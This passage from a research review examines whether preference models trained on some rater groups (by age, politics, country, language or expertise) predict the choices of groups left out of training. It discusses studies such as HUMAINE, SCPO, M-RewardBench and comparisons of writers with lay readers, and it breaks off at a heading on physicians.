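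This ranking may be partly an artifact of the method. If a preference model gives all the answers to a question nearly the same score, the softmax spreads its percentages almost evenly. The model will then seem to match the most divided groups best, even though it barely distinguishes between the answers. People with strong ideologies probably answer more uniformly, so they would seem to match it poorly. Survey questions with a fixed list of answers are also quite unlike the conversations that preference models are trained on.

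Elle tested whether preference models would match a group better if the prompt described a member of that group. None of the three ways of writing the description reliably improved the match, and most models matched the groups better without a description. Most of the data dates from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

The audit can suggest which groups a preference model serves badly. But Elle did not train any models or leave out any groups, so the audit can't show whether recruiting more raters from those groups would help.

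### Chatbots trained on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did train models on single groups, but these were chatbots rather than preference models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

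Groups used the scales differently. In the researchers' statistical model, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated responses as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did on the same measure. Raters within groups also disagreed a lot, and Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44.

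Ali and colleagues used DPO to tune separate chatbots on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. Each group in a pair supplied the same number of ratings, which avoids one of the main problems in Lerner and colleagues' study. GPT-4o-mini then scored what the chatbots wrote. The results below are averages over seven language models:

| Training groups compared | Quality scored | Difference |
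|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the effect of training. Tuning on all participants' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained chatbots, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The method of combining conflicting ratings also had a larger effect than the raters' gender. Training on the majority's rating of each response, instead of every individual rating, lowered toxicity by only 0.158.

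The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change how a chatbot behaves, but not that either group would prefer the chatbot trained on its own ratings, because GPT-4o-mini did all the scoring. A chatbot trained on conservatives' ratings might really be less emotionally aware, or GPT-4o-mini might share liberals' idea of what emotional awareness is. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this is little reassurance if the experts share that idea too. Having new liberal and conservative raters judge both chatbots would give a transfer matrix and largely settle the question.

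### Age and the ranking of chatbots

The largest of these studies suggests that age matters more than ethnicity or politics. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes an evaluation called HUMAINE, which recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots. After at least three turns, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and compared the chatbots on four specific qualities.

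The researchers ranked 28 chatbots with an extended Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot an overall score and then adjusts it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Estimating these adjustments together helps to separate them. If young people are more often Democrats, for instance, the researchers can still tell whether a preference is associated with age or with party.

On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. The difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the youngest group and tenth in the oldest.

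These are real differences in which chatbots people like, but ranks can exaggerate them. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places. Preferences may also differ partly because the groups ask for different things. Younger people might prefer a chatbot that is better at what they ask for, even if older people would agree with them about any given answer.

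HUMAINE did not stratify participants by gender, so it can't show that age matters more than gender. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and stands to gain if developers decide they need demographically balanced samples. The team has released its dataset, so other researchers can check the results.

As in the earlier example with nurses, a preference model trained without older people might rank the chatbots wrongly for them while losing very little accuracy. Older people also declared ties more often than people aged 18 to 34 (in 12.5% of comparisons versus 9.7%), so a model might predict their preferences slightly less accurately even if they had been well represented in training.

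Differences in style could explain why groups like different chatbots. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, studied people's preferences among language models' answers to moral dilemmas and found significant demographic divides. Wording features, such as tentative phrases and verbs associated with power, helped predict which answers different groups preferred. A preference model can easily learn to reward or penalize tentative phrasing. If the groups in its rater pool like tentative answers and an absent group doesn't, the model will consistently overrate tentative answers for that group.

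### No leave-one-group-out test of chat preferences found

A limited search found no leave-one-group-out test on people's choices between chatbot answers that used demographic groups as the folds, though one may exist. Some recent work has parts of the design. *PEBS* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter preference model that was trained on 1,113 PRISM participants and was 64.0% accurate on 278 others, which is close to a test on a random-rater fold. Training a second copy of the model on the same number of people, all under 55, and testing both copies on the same held-out people aged 55 and over would give a group gap for age.

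*PAFO* (2026) describes a method that starts with a preference model trained on all users, then trains it further on data from a minority group. This may produce a better model for that group, but the method can't replace a leave-one-group-out test because the first stage includes every group.

The safety dataset DICES looks well suited to holding out one demographic group at a time, because all of its raters judged the same conversations. *GRASP* (2023) uses data from 104 of these raters to analyze disagreement within and between demographic groups. The search found no experiment that trained a model on some of these groups and tested it on another. Such an experiment would be difficult because 350 conversations are very few to train on.

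The way DICES combines ratings can also hide differences between groups. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), a rater's overall rating of a conversation is "unsafe" if they answer "yes" to any of 16 questions, on subjects such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If one group objects to a conversation because it is biased and another because it is misleading, their overall ratings will be identical. Researchers who hold out groups in DICES should therefore test the separate categories as well as the overall rating.

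HUMAINE is a better starting point for preferences. Its participants made about 24,000 overall comparisons, or roughly one each, so correlation between the same person's judgments barely widens the margin of error. If a third of the comparisons came from people aged 55 and over, and a preference model was right about 70% of the time, researchers could measure its accuracy on that group to within about one percentage point. They would need the text of the conversations as well as the verdicts, and would have to match the age groups on the topics they chose.

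## Leaving out countries and languages

A limited search found no published study that trained a preference model on people's choices between chatbot answers, left out one country's raters, and then tested the model on them. The closest experiment, in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), does the opposite by fine-tuning an existing preference model on one country's raters at a time.

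### Seven countries in PRISM

Oh and colleagues used PRISM, setting aside the United States and Britain, whose opinions they regard as the majority view, and choosing seven other countries with more than 20 participants each. Starting with a small open preference model from the OpenAssistant project, they trained on 85% of the participants in each country and tested on the other 15%, so the test raters were new people from the same country.

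| Country | Test pairs | Existing model | After fine-tuning on that country | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 122 | 51.6% | 60.9% | +9.3 |
| New Zealand | 359 | 56.5% | 62.6% | +6.0 |
| Chile | 462 | 54.5% | 60.0% | +5.5 |
| Canada | 346 | 60.4% | 63.6% | +3.2 |
| Israel | 284 | 63.0% | 66.0% | +2.9 |
| Australia | 411 | 59.6% | 59.9% | +0.3 |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.1% | 61.8% | −2.3 |
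| **Average** | | 58.6% | 62.1% | +3.6 |

The numbers of test pairs are estimates calculated from the published percentages. The largest change, a gain of 9.3 points after fine-tuning on Mexican raters, is a net change of only about 11 pairs. The fine-tuned model corrected about 20 of the 59 pairs that the existing model had got wrong and got wrong about 9 of the 63 it had got right. The margin of error on the gain is about ±8.5 points even if every pair came from a different person. South Africa's loss is a net change of about six pairs and could easily be noise. The published error bars are much narrower because they cover only the variation between three training runs. The average improvement over all seven countries is probably real.

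### Why this is not yet a country effect

A model fine-tuned on PRISM's Mexican raters learns about the dataset as well as about Mexicans. It learns what kinds of prompts PRISM participants wrote, how the chatbots of late 2023 answered them, and how people used the rating scale. It could learn these things from any country's raters.

In one of the paper's Canadian examples, for example, a participant who felt old asked how to start learning Japanese. One chatbot said that many people find Japanese easier to learn than some other languages. The other replied as if it were the participant, saying that it was 58 and had always been fascinated by Japan. The participant preferred the first reply, but the OpenAssistant model scored the second far higher. The participant's preference isn't particularly distinctive of Canada, since the second reply imitated the question instead of answering it.

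The missing control is the OpenAssistant model fine-tuned on an equal number of PRISM pairs from the other six countries and tested on the same Mexican raters. If it also reaches about 61%, the gain came from training on PRISM data in general. If it stays near 52%, the Mexican raters' data supplied something that the other countries' data didn't. Oh and colleagues already have a fine-tuned model for each country, so they could produce a transfer matrix without further training by testing each model on all seven sets of test raters. To compare the rows fairly, they would need to retrain the models on equal amounts of data.

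Results with a second model suggest that much of the gain had little to do with countries. Tülu 3, a larger preference model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 62.6% before fine-tuning and 62.9% afterwards. On the Mexican test pairs it started at 51.6%, the same as the OpenAssistant model, but rose only to 52.2%. If Mexicans had distinctive preferences that a model could learn from the training data, Tülu 3 should have learned them too, unless the fine-tuning settings suited it badly.

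### Filtering and weighting a country's judgments

Oh and colleagues mainly wanted to improve fine-tuning for one country. Their method, SCPO, uses the existing model (the "global model") as a reference point for identifying what is unusual about that country's judgments.

The first step is filtering. With y⁺ and y⁻ again standing for the preferred and rejected responses, and r_glo for the global model's score, the method keeps a pair only if

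σ(r_glo(x, y⁺) − r_glo(x, y⁻)) < τ.

The left side is the global model's probability that a rater prefers y⁺. With τ = 0.5, the method keeps only the pairs on which the global model disagrees with the rater, about 41% of the training data. With τ = 0.7, it also keeps pairs on which the global model agrees with the rater but with low confidence, which brings the total to 58%.

The second step gives each remaining pair a weight:

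W = min(e^((r_glo(x, y⁺) − r_glo(x, y⁻)) / β), 1).

The method then multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the pair by W. If the global model agrees with the rater, W is 1. The more strongly it disagrees, the smaller W becomes, and β controls how quickly. (One sentence in the paper describes this the wrong way round, but the formula and the worked examples agree.)

On a Canadian question about whether Nietzsche was wrong, the global model scored the preferred answer −0.89 and the rejected one 0.51. With β = 1, W is e^(−1.40), or 0.25. On the question about learning Japanese, the preferred answer scored 6.25 below the rejected one, so W is about 0.002 and the pair has almost no effect on training.

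The weights are meant to protect the model from careless ratings and extreme opinions while it learns subtler differences. However, they depend only on how strongly a rating conflicts with the global model's prediction. If most people in a country firmly rejected a kind of answer that the global model scores highly, the method would treat their judgments much like accidental clicks.

### Results where a country's raters and the global model disagree

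Oh and colleagues also report accuracy on only the test pairs where the global model disagrees with the country's rater. The global model scores 0% on this subset by definition. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the size of the subset. All figures are averages over the seven countries.

| Training on the country's data | All test pairs | Pairs the global model got wrong | Pairs it got right |
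|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 36% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | about 92% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | about 78% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | about 88% |

Filtering alone made the model less accurate than a coin toss. Every pair left in its training data contradicts the global model, so the easiest way to fit the data is to reverse the global model's scores. The filtered model did roughly that, correcting most of the global model's errors but getting wrong most of the pairs the global model had gotten right. Training or testing only on disagreements risks the same mistake. A high score on this subset may just mean that the model reverses the global model's scores.

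The tuned version of the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points overall. Its settings, τ = 0.7 and β = 1.1, were also the best in a search over the countries' preferences. If that search used the test pairs, 63.4% is slightly too high. With Tülu 3, weighting alone reached 63.0% accuracy, barely above the 62.6% without fine-tuning, and adding the filter lowered accuracy to 61.4%.

In one useful control, Oh and colleagues replaced the filter with a random selection of the same number of pairs from the same country. With the same weighting, the random selection reached 60.3% and the real filter 63.7%. This shows that the choice of pairs matters, but it doesn't test whether the country matters, because both selections came from the same country.

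They also tested SCPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from many countries. SCPO raised the similarity between the model's scores and people's answers from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, averaged over Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. They chose countries where SCPO had already done best on PRISM, and this choice favors the method. As with Elle's audit of preference models, the similarity can also change just because the model's scores become more or less spread out.

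### Cultural zones and judgments of safety

People's ratings of whether content is safe are better evidence that countries differ. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records and found eight datasets that report both the demographics and the countries of their raters. They then sorted the raters into the cultural zones of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which groups countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey and by their history and religion.

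In the statistical model fitted to each dataset, a rating is the sum of an overall average, the strictness of the rater, the severity of the item, and random noise. Adding the rater's cultural zone to a model that already included age, gender and (where available) ethnicity improved the fit in six of the eight datasets.

The improvement was modest. Cultural zones explained an average of 4.6% of the differences in strictness between raters that demographics did not explain. The figure was 18.5% for CulturalFrames, but raters from each culture judged different images in that dataset, so the images may account for some of it. Without CulturalFrames the average was 2.7%, and for PRISM alone the figure was 1.1%.

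This result is also hard to apply to preference models because the analysis tests whether people in some zones are stricter overall. If everyone in a country rates every answer 10 points lower, their choices between two answers stay the same, and a preference model trained elsewhere would predict them just as well. A group gap appears only if people rank the answers in a different order.

Saakyan and colleagues' second analysis looks at individual items. They divide the map into four quadrants, according to whether a country leans traditional or secular and towards survival or self-expression. An item is "culturally sensitive" if raters from exactly one quadrant probably consider it unsafe. To decide this, they:

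1. count how many of a quadrant's n raters called the item unsafe, and call this k;
2. calculate H, the probability that a majority of people in the quadrant would call it unsafe, from a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution;
3. multiply H for one quadrant by 1 − H for each of the others, and flag the item if the result is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant.

For instance, all five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant objected to a comment that called something "disgusting" and asked when the Catholic Church would "wise up", but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. H is 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so the product is 0.98.

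About 10% of items met this definition in most datasets. Saakyan and colleagues describe this as the share of unsafe content that a rater pool without enough cultural variety would miss. But the figure is a share of all the items, not only the unsafe ones, and it adds up the items flagged by every quadrant. A developer who leaves out one quadrant would miss only the items flagged by that quadrant:

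| Dataset | Secular, self-expression | Secular, survival | Traditional, survival | Traditional, self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE (generated images) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| DICES (chatbot conversations) | 2.3% | no raters | 10.8% | no raters |
| D3CODE (online comments) | 2.8% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| CREHate (online posts) | 2.1% | 5.9% | no raters | 3.1% |

In the three datasets with raters from the traditional, survival quadrant, leaving out that quadrant would matter more than leaving out any other. This may be because its raters have different values or just a lower threshold for calling things unsafe. Adding those raters to the pool wouldn't solve the problem if everyone's votes went into one majority, because the other quadrants would usually outvote them, as the other raters outvoted the nurses in the earlier example.

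Chance also produces some of these items. If two quadrants had five raters each and every rater had a 20% chance of calling an item unsafe, the rule would flag about 9% of items even though the quadrants don't differ. Chance is less of a concern in DICES, which has about 52 raters per item, than in CREHate, where some quadrants have only five. Under a stricter threshold of 0.7, the overall rate falls to about 3%.

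None of this involved training a model without one of the zones, but the data in *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) would make that possible. The dataset contains judgments of more than 4,500 sentences by over 4,000 people in 21 countries, balanced by age and gender. The countries belong to eight regions, so researchers could train a classifier of offensive language on seven and test it on the eighth. This would still be a test on single texts, but it would show how much of the disagreement a model can predict from the other regions.

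### Separating language from culture

A model trained on Americans writing English can fail on Mexicans writing Spanish for two reasons: it may read Spanish less well, or Mexicans may prefer different answers. Four tests would separate them:

| | Judgments by the original raters | Judgments by raters in another country |
|---|---|---|
| **Original language** | Ordinary held-out test | Only the people change |
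| **Another language** | Only the language changes | Both change |

Oh and colleagues' experiment belongs in the top right because nearly all of PRISM is in English. They warn that their models may not predict what people in Chile or Israel prefer in Spanish or Hebrew.

CREHate also varies the raters' country while keeping the language fixed. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judge the same 1,580 English posts. Five people in each country labeled each post as hateful or not, and the majority label became that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% of the posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

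Some disagreement between countries is inevitable with only five votes from each. To control for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 judgments of each post and measured how often the groups' majorities agreed. The average agreement between countries was 2.58 standard deviations below the average for random groups. Countries with similar cultural norms also agreed more (the correlation between cultural distance and agreement was −0.66). Similarly, *Cultural Compass* (2023) reports that dimensions from surveys of cultural values help predict how well offensive-language detection transfers from one dataset to another.

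One weakness is that the researchers recruited raters through different companies in different countries. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, but Singapore was also the only country where they used the company Tictag, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the country or from Tictag's workers.

### Translating the text and keeping the judgments

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) changes only the language. It uses Google Translate to translate the comparisons in RewardBench into 23 languages and keeps the original verdicts about which response was better. Compared with English, generative preference models, which write out a verdict, lost an average of 3 points, while those that output a score lost more than 8.

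These losses measure how well the models process other languages, plus any damage from translation. They don't show that a model trained on English speakers' preferences fails to predict those of Greek or Korean speakers, because no Greek or Korean speakers chose between the responses. Gureja and colleagues also removed some prompts about concepts specific to English, and such prompts are among the most likely to divide people from different countries. Only a small, separate part of the benchmark uses its own human ratings, and it covers the quality of translations between English and German or Chinese.

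The language gap has also narrowed. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, the best model in the original study, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged about 83%. By 2025, an open Qwen3 model had reached 92.3% on the same languages, and a model that outputs a score had reached 90.1% (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*). *CroCo* (2026) describes two newer models that also beat the original study's results.

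When only the language changes, training in the new language may not help. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate preference model on each version and tested it on a translated RewardBench. In all four languages, the model trained in English was more accurate than the model trained in the test language, by 4 to 6 points with one base model and 3 to 4 with another.

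Every version had the same labels, so the experiment involved no Korean raters, and its results don't show that leaving out Koreans improves predictions for Koreans. The English model also had the advantage of learning from original text instead of a machine translation. Most of its lead came from reasoning tasks such as checking code. On ordinary chat in Chinese, it was less accurate than the Chinese-trained model, by 14 points with one base model and 11 points with the other.

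Researchers can reduce the language gap without any labels in the new language. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that trains a preference model on labeled English comparisons and unlabeled text in another language, such as Korean. The model has a second output, called a critic, which learns to give English and Korean texts different average scores. The rest of the model learns to represent the texts so that the critic can't separate the two languages, while still predicting the English preferences. What the model learns about good answers in English should then carry over to Korean.

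Wu and Choudhury tested this on Reddit users' preferences between answers, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Training on English alone gave an average accuracy of 62.1%. DIAL raised it to 66.1% without labels in the test language, about the same as the 65.9% average for models trained on those labels.

It would not do the same for a new population. Wu and Choudhury prove a limit on the model's error in the new domain:

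error in the new domain ≤ error in the original domain + (K/2) × W₁,

where W₁ measures how different the texts in the two domains are, and K measures how sharply the model's score can change between similar texts. The proof assumes that the same true preferences apply in both domains. If Singaporeans and South Africans judge identical English posts, W₁ is zero and the formula promises no extra error, yet Lee and colleagues found different labels on 26% of posts. No adjustment to how a model represents text can reveal that new people want something else.

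### Changing the cultural content

Two newer datasets use questions about particular cultures instead of translated comparisons. CARB, by Zhang and colleagues, covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four areas: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use. A preference model has to pick the best of four responses, so random guessing would score 25%. The top model, the same Qwen3 system, scored 76.5%, and models did worst on values.

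A strong language model wrote each of CARB's right answers from a correct reference about the culture, such as an entry in a cultural guide or results from the World Values Survey. Other models wrote the wrong answers from references about a different culture. Three annotators then checked 200 sets of responses for each culture, with over 80% agreement. Because no group of raters chose the right answers, CARB tests whether a preference model can identify answers that match references about Thailand, for example, rather than whether it can predict which answers Thai people will choose.

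Zhang and colleagues found a weakness in some preference models that could distort a test on a left-out country. They edited responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Some edits changed a cultural fact, while others only removed the culture's name, reworded the sentence or switched the language. The best models reacted mainly to the changed facts, while weaker ones reacted more to the superficial edits. If a weak model does badly on raters from a new country, the cause may be that their conversations name the country less often or use another language.

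Training on cultural data helps a lot. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out cultural criteria before judging, and its score on CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. The data probably mattered more than the criteria, since an earlier method's score rose from 54.6% to 75.5% after similar retraining.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected native speakers' ratings of chatbots' answers to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab, Japanese and other cultures. There were only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese main raters, so a model trained on their ratings could learn individual tastes as well as cultural ones. Additional raters largely agreed with them, but this was to be expected because Guo and colleagues had excluded controversial questions on which people within a culture might differ.

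They used the ratings to train chatbots, not a preference model, and one experiment looks like a transfer matrix. They trained a Llama model on equal numbers of comparisons about the local culture or about foreign ones, and GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 10:

| | Tested on Chinese culture | Tested on foreign cultures |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on Chinese culture** | 4.87 | 4.70 |
| **Trained on foreign cultures** | 4.69 | 4.85 |

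Training on the matching culture added 0.17 points on average. In the Arabic version, the same calculation gives −0.08. But the rows differ in what the questions were about. The Chinese raters also judged the answers about foreign cultures, so Guo and colleagues left out topics rather than raters.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to having the data needed for a test on left-out countries. Native speakers of 47 language varieties judged 6,423 pairs of responses. The data are split by prompt, so every variety appears in both the training and the test set. But because the dataset includes both European and South American varieties of Spanish and Portuguese, researchers could train on one and test on the other, which would change the country while keeping most of the language the same.

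A test that leaves out one variety would be imprecise, because each variety has only about 137 pairs, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±8 points on its accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues also gave raters detailed scoring rules to make their judgments less subjective. These rules make the ratings more reliable, but they also discourage raters from expressing the differences in taste that the test is meant to detect. Community Alignment, whose raters in five countries followed their own opinions, avoids both problems and is probably the best place to start.

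## Leaving out experts or non-experts

A preference model trained on American raters can predict Brazilian raters' preferences badly without either group being wrong. But experts can notice mistakes that laypeople miss. A doctor might reject an answer that a layperson likes because the doctor prefers a more cautious tone, or because the answer recommends twice the safe dose of a drug. The disagreement about tone is a matter of values, but the dose is an error, and the layperson would presumably choose differently after hearing about it. If errors like this explain why a model trained on laypeople predicts doctors' preferences badly, its training labels are faulty, and the developer should correct them instead of looking for a compromise between the two groups.

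When only one response is correct, a model trained on experts should do badly at predicting raters who chose the wrong one. The own-group advantage in a transfer matrix doesn't distinguish this from other losses of accuracy, so it is a poor summary for such comparisons.

### Separating errors from differences of value

Researchers can separate the two explanations in four steps:

1. Sort the test comparisons into two sets. In the first, a computer test or an agreed reference shows that one response is right and the other wrong. In the second, both are right, and they differ in tone, length or style.
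2. Have experts and non-experts judge both sets, and calculate a separate transfer matrix for each.
3. Show some of the comparisons to the non-experts again, with the facts they lacked, such as the maximum safe dose. The note should not say which response is better.
4. Have other non-experts judge the same comparisons again without a note, because people change some of their answers on a second look anyway.

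Suppose experts and non-experts first choose differently on 30 of 100 comparisons. In the second round, non-experts without a note disagree with experts on 26, and those given a note with the facts disagree on 12. Judging again therefore accounts for 4 of the original disagreements, and the facts account for another 14. The remaining 12 may reflect different values, although the note could also have left out something important.

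Experts can lack information too. A doctor may not realize that most patients would misunderstand a term in the answer, so a thorough test would also show experts which parts of the answer the non-experts did not understand.

Many comparisons mix correctness with taste, and it helps to ask raters about each separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall verdict was therefore probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

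### How often labelers agreed with researchers

In early work on training language models from human preferences, the experts were usually the researchers themselves. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), freelancers working through Scale AI picked the best of four texts, and two of the researchers judged a sample of the same comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) had labelers choose between two summaries of a Reddit post and trained the labelers to match the researchers' judgments. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead selected crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the chatbot and didn't filter them on agreement.

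| Task | Labelers with researchers | Researchers with each other | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, cheerful story continuations | 44% (±5) | 62% (±5) | 25% |
| 2019, summaries of Reddit posts | 38% (±5) | 61% (±5) | 25% |
| 2020, summaries of Reddit posts | 77% (±2) | 73% (±4) | 50% |
| 2022, helpful and harmless chat | about 63% | – | 50% |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% for labelers with researchers, but the table in its appendix shows that these are the figures for labelers with each other.)

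The rows are easier to compare after correcting for chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, agreement between labelers and researchers was 25 and 17 in 2019, 54 in 2020, and 26 in 2022. Agreement among researchers was between 46 and 49 in both OpenAI studies, so the improvement in 2020 came from the labelers.

That improvement is weak evidence that ordinary readers share researchers' standards. During training, Stiennon and colleagues told labelers which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and kept only those who agreed often enough and worked fast enough. OpenAI later screened InstructGPT's labelers for agreement too. Labelers trained this way make fewer errors, but they also pick up the researchers' tastes, such as how much to value a short summary over a complete one.

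The 2019 summaries show why OpenAI made the change. Labelers agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%), which suggests that they shared a different standard, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The model trained on their choices mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Copied summaries did tend to be accurate, so the labelers' preference had some basis, but the researchers hadn't wanted to reward copying.

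Researchers also miss things. In the 2020 study, they agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they discussed. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had overlooked, or one may have deferred to the other.

Crowdworkers' errors are still a concern. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers and an AI judge scored how well chatbots support people's control over their own decisions. The researchers inspected cases where the two differed and tended to side with the AI judge. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. But the researchers also wrote the AI judge's instructions, so they may have agreed with its scores because those instructions reflected their own standards.

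These studies compared raters, but none reports training separate preference models on the researchers' and the labelers' choices and testing each model on both groups.

### Writers and ordinary readers

The clearest recent evidence that experts and non-experts disagree comes from creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The judges, 28 people from leading American creative writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers, chose between a human excerpt and an AI one without knowing which was which. In one condition, the AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works.

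These are the shares of judgments that favored the AI excerpt for writing quality:

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with instructions and examples** | 27% | 57% |
| **AI fine-tuned on the author's books** | 58% | 70% |

The first row is calculated from the published odds ratios. The paper describes these as a six- to eightfold preference for human text among the writers, but its ratios compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the size of the preference. The writers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one.

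In the first row, most general readers prefer the AI style but most writers do not, so a preference model that learned to favor that style from general readers would correctly predict only 27% of the writers' choices. In the second row, most people in both groups prefer the AI excerpt, so favoring the AI style would work about as well as possible for both. As with religious and secular raters, the size of the gap depends on which responses people compare. The AI models in the first row date from 2024, so the split may differ with current models.

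General readers also disagreed with each other much more than the writers did. In the first condition, their kappa for writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that two general readers agreed about 55% of the time and two writers about 77%. By the earlier formula for the agreement ceiling, a model could correctly predict at most about 66% of general readers' choices, while the limit for writers could be as high as 87%.

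*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzed the reasons that the 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, while writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery. This looks like a difference in values rather than an oversight by the lay judges, since a reader can reasonably want a passage to be easy to follow.

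The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the writers' tendency to reject text that an AI detector flagged. General readers may not mind clichés, or they may not notice them. Marking the clichés and asking these readers to choose again would help show which. The writers' taste may be narrower than that of experts in general, because they were all 25 to 35 years old, lived in the United States and came from similar programs.

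*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with the same pattern, in which average readers favored AI stories and literary experts favored human ones. It groups readers by the text features that predict their ratings. One of the two main types, made up mostly of lay readers, values readability and varied vocabulary. Such groups, like the clusters of Sorensen and colleagues, could capture differences in taste better than sorting readers by academic degree.

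### A preference model trained on writers' edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a preference model on experts and tested it on a crowd. The training data were 1,000 AI-written passages and professional writers' edited versions of them, with each edited version treated as the better one. They tested the model on four sets of comparisons labeled by experts and one labeled by visitors to Arena. The last column shows Skywork, a general-purpose preference model that they didn't retrain.

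| Test set | Labels from | Trained on writers' edits | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (human and AI text) | Experts | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Art or Artifice (long stories) | Experts | 80.6% | 68.1% |
| LAMP (AI drafts and edited versions) | Experts | 72.6% | 54.2% |
| Style Mimic (human text only) | Experts | 67.3% | 34.0% |
| LM Arena (AI text only) | Crowd | 51.0% | 55.8% |

The model trained on writers' edits did no better than chance at predicting the crowd's choices. The texts changed along with the raters, so this may not mean that writers' standards are useless for predicting the crowd. The near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror came from telling human text from AI text, which an AI detector did equally well and which doesn't help when both responses come from AI. The Arena votes were also hard for everything the researchers tested, with a top score of 59.6%.

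The study also lacks a model trained only on the crowd's votes. If such a model reached 60% on new Arena votes, the writers' edits would be a poor substitute for the crowd's own labels. If it also scored near 50%, the crowd's votes would be hard to predict even from its own labels. Having ordinary readers judge the LAMP pairs and writers judge the Arena pairs would separate the effect of the raters from that of the texts.

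### Physicians

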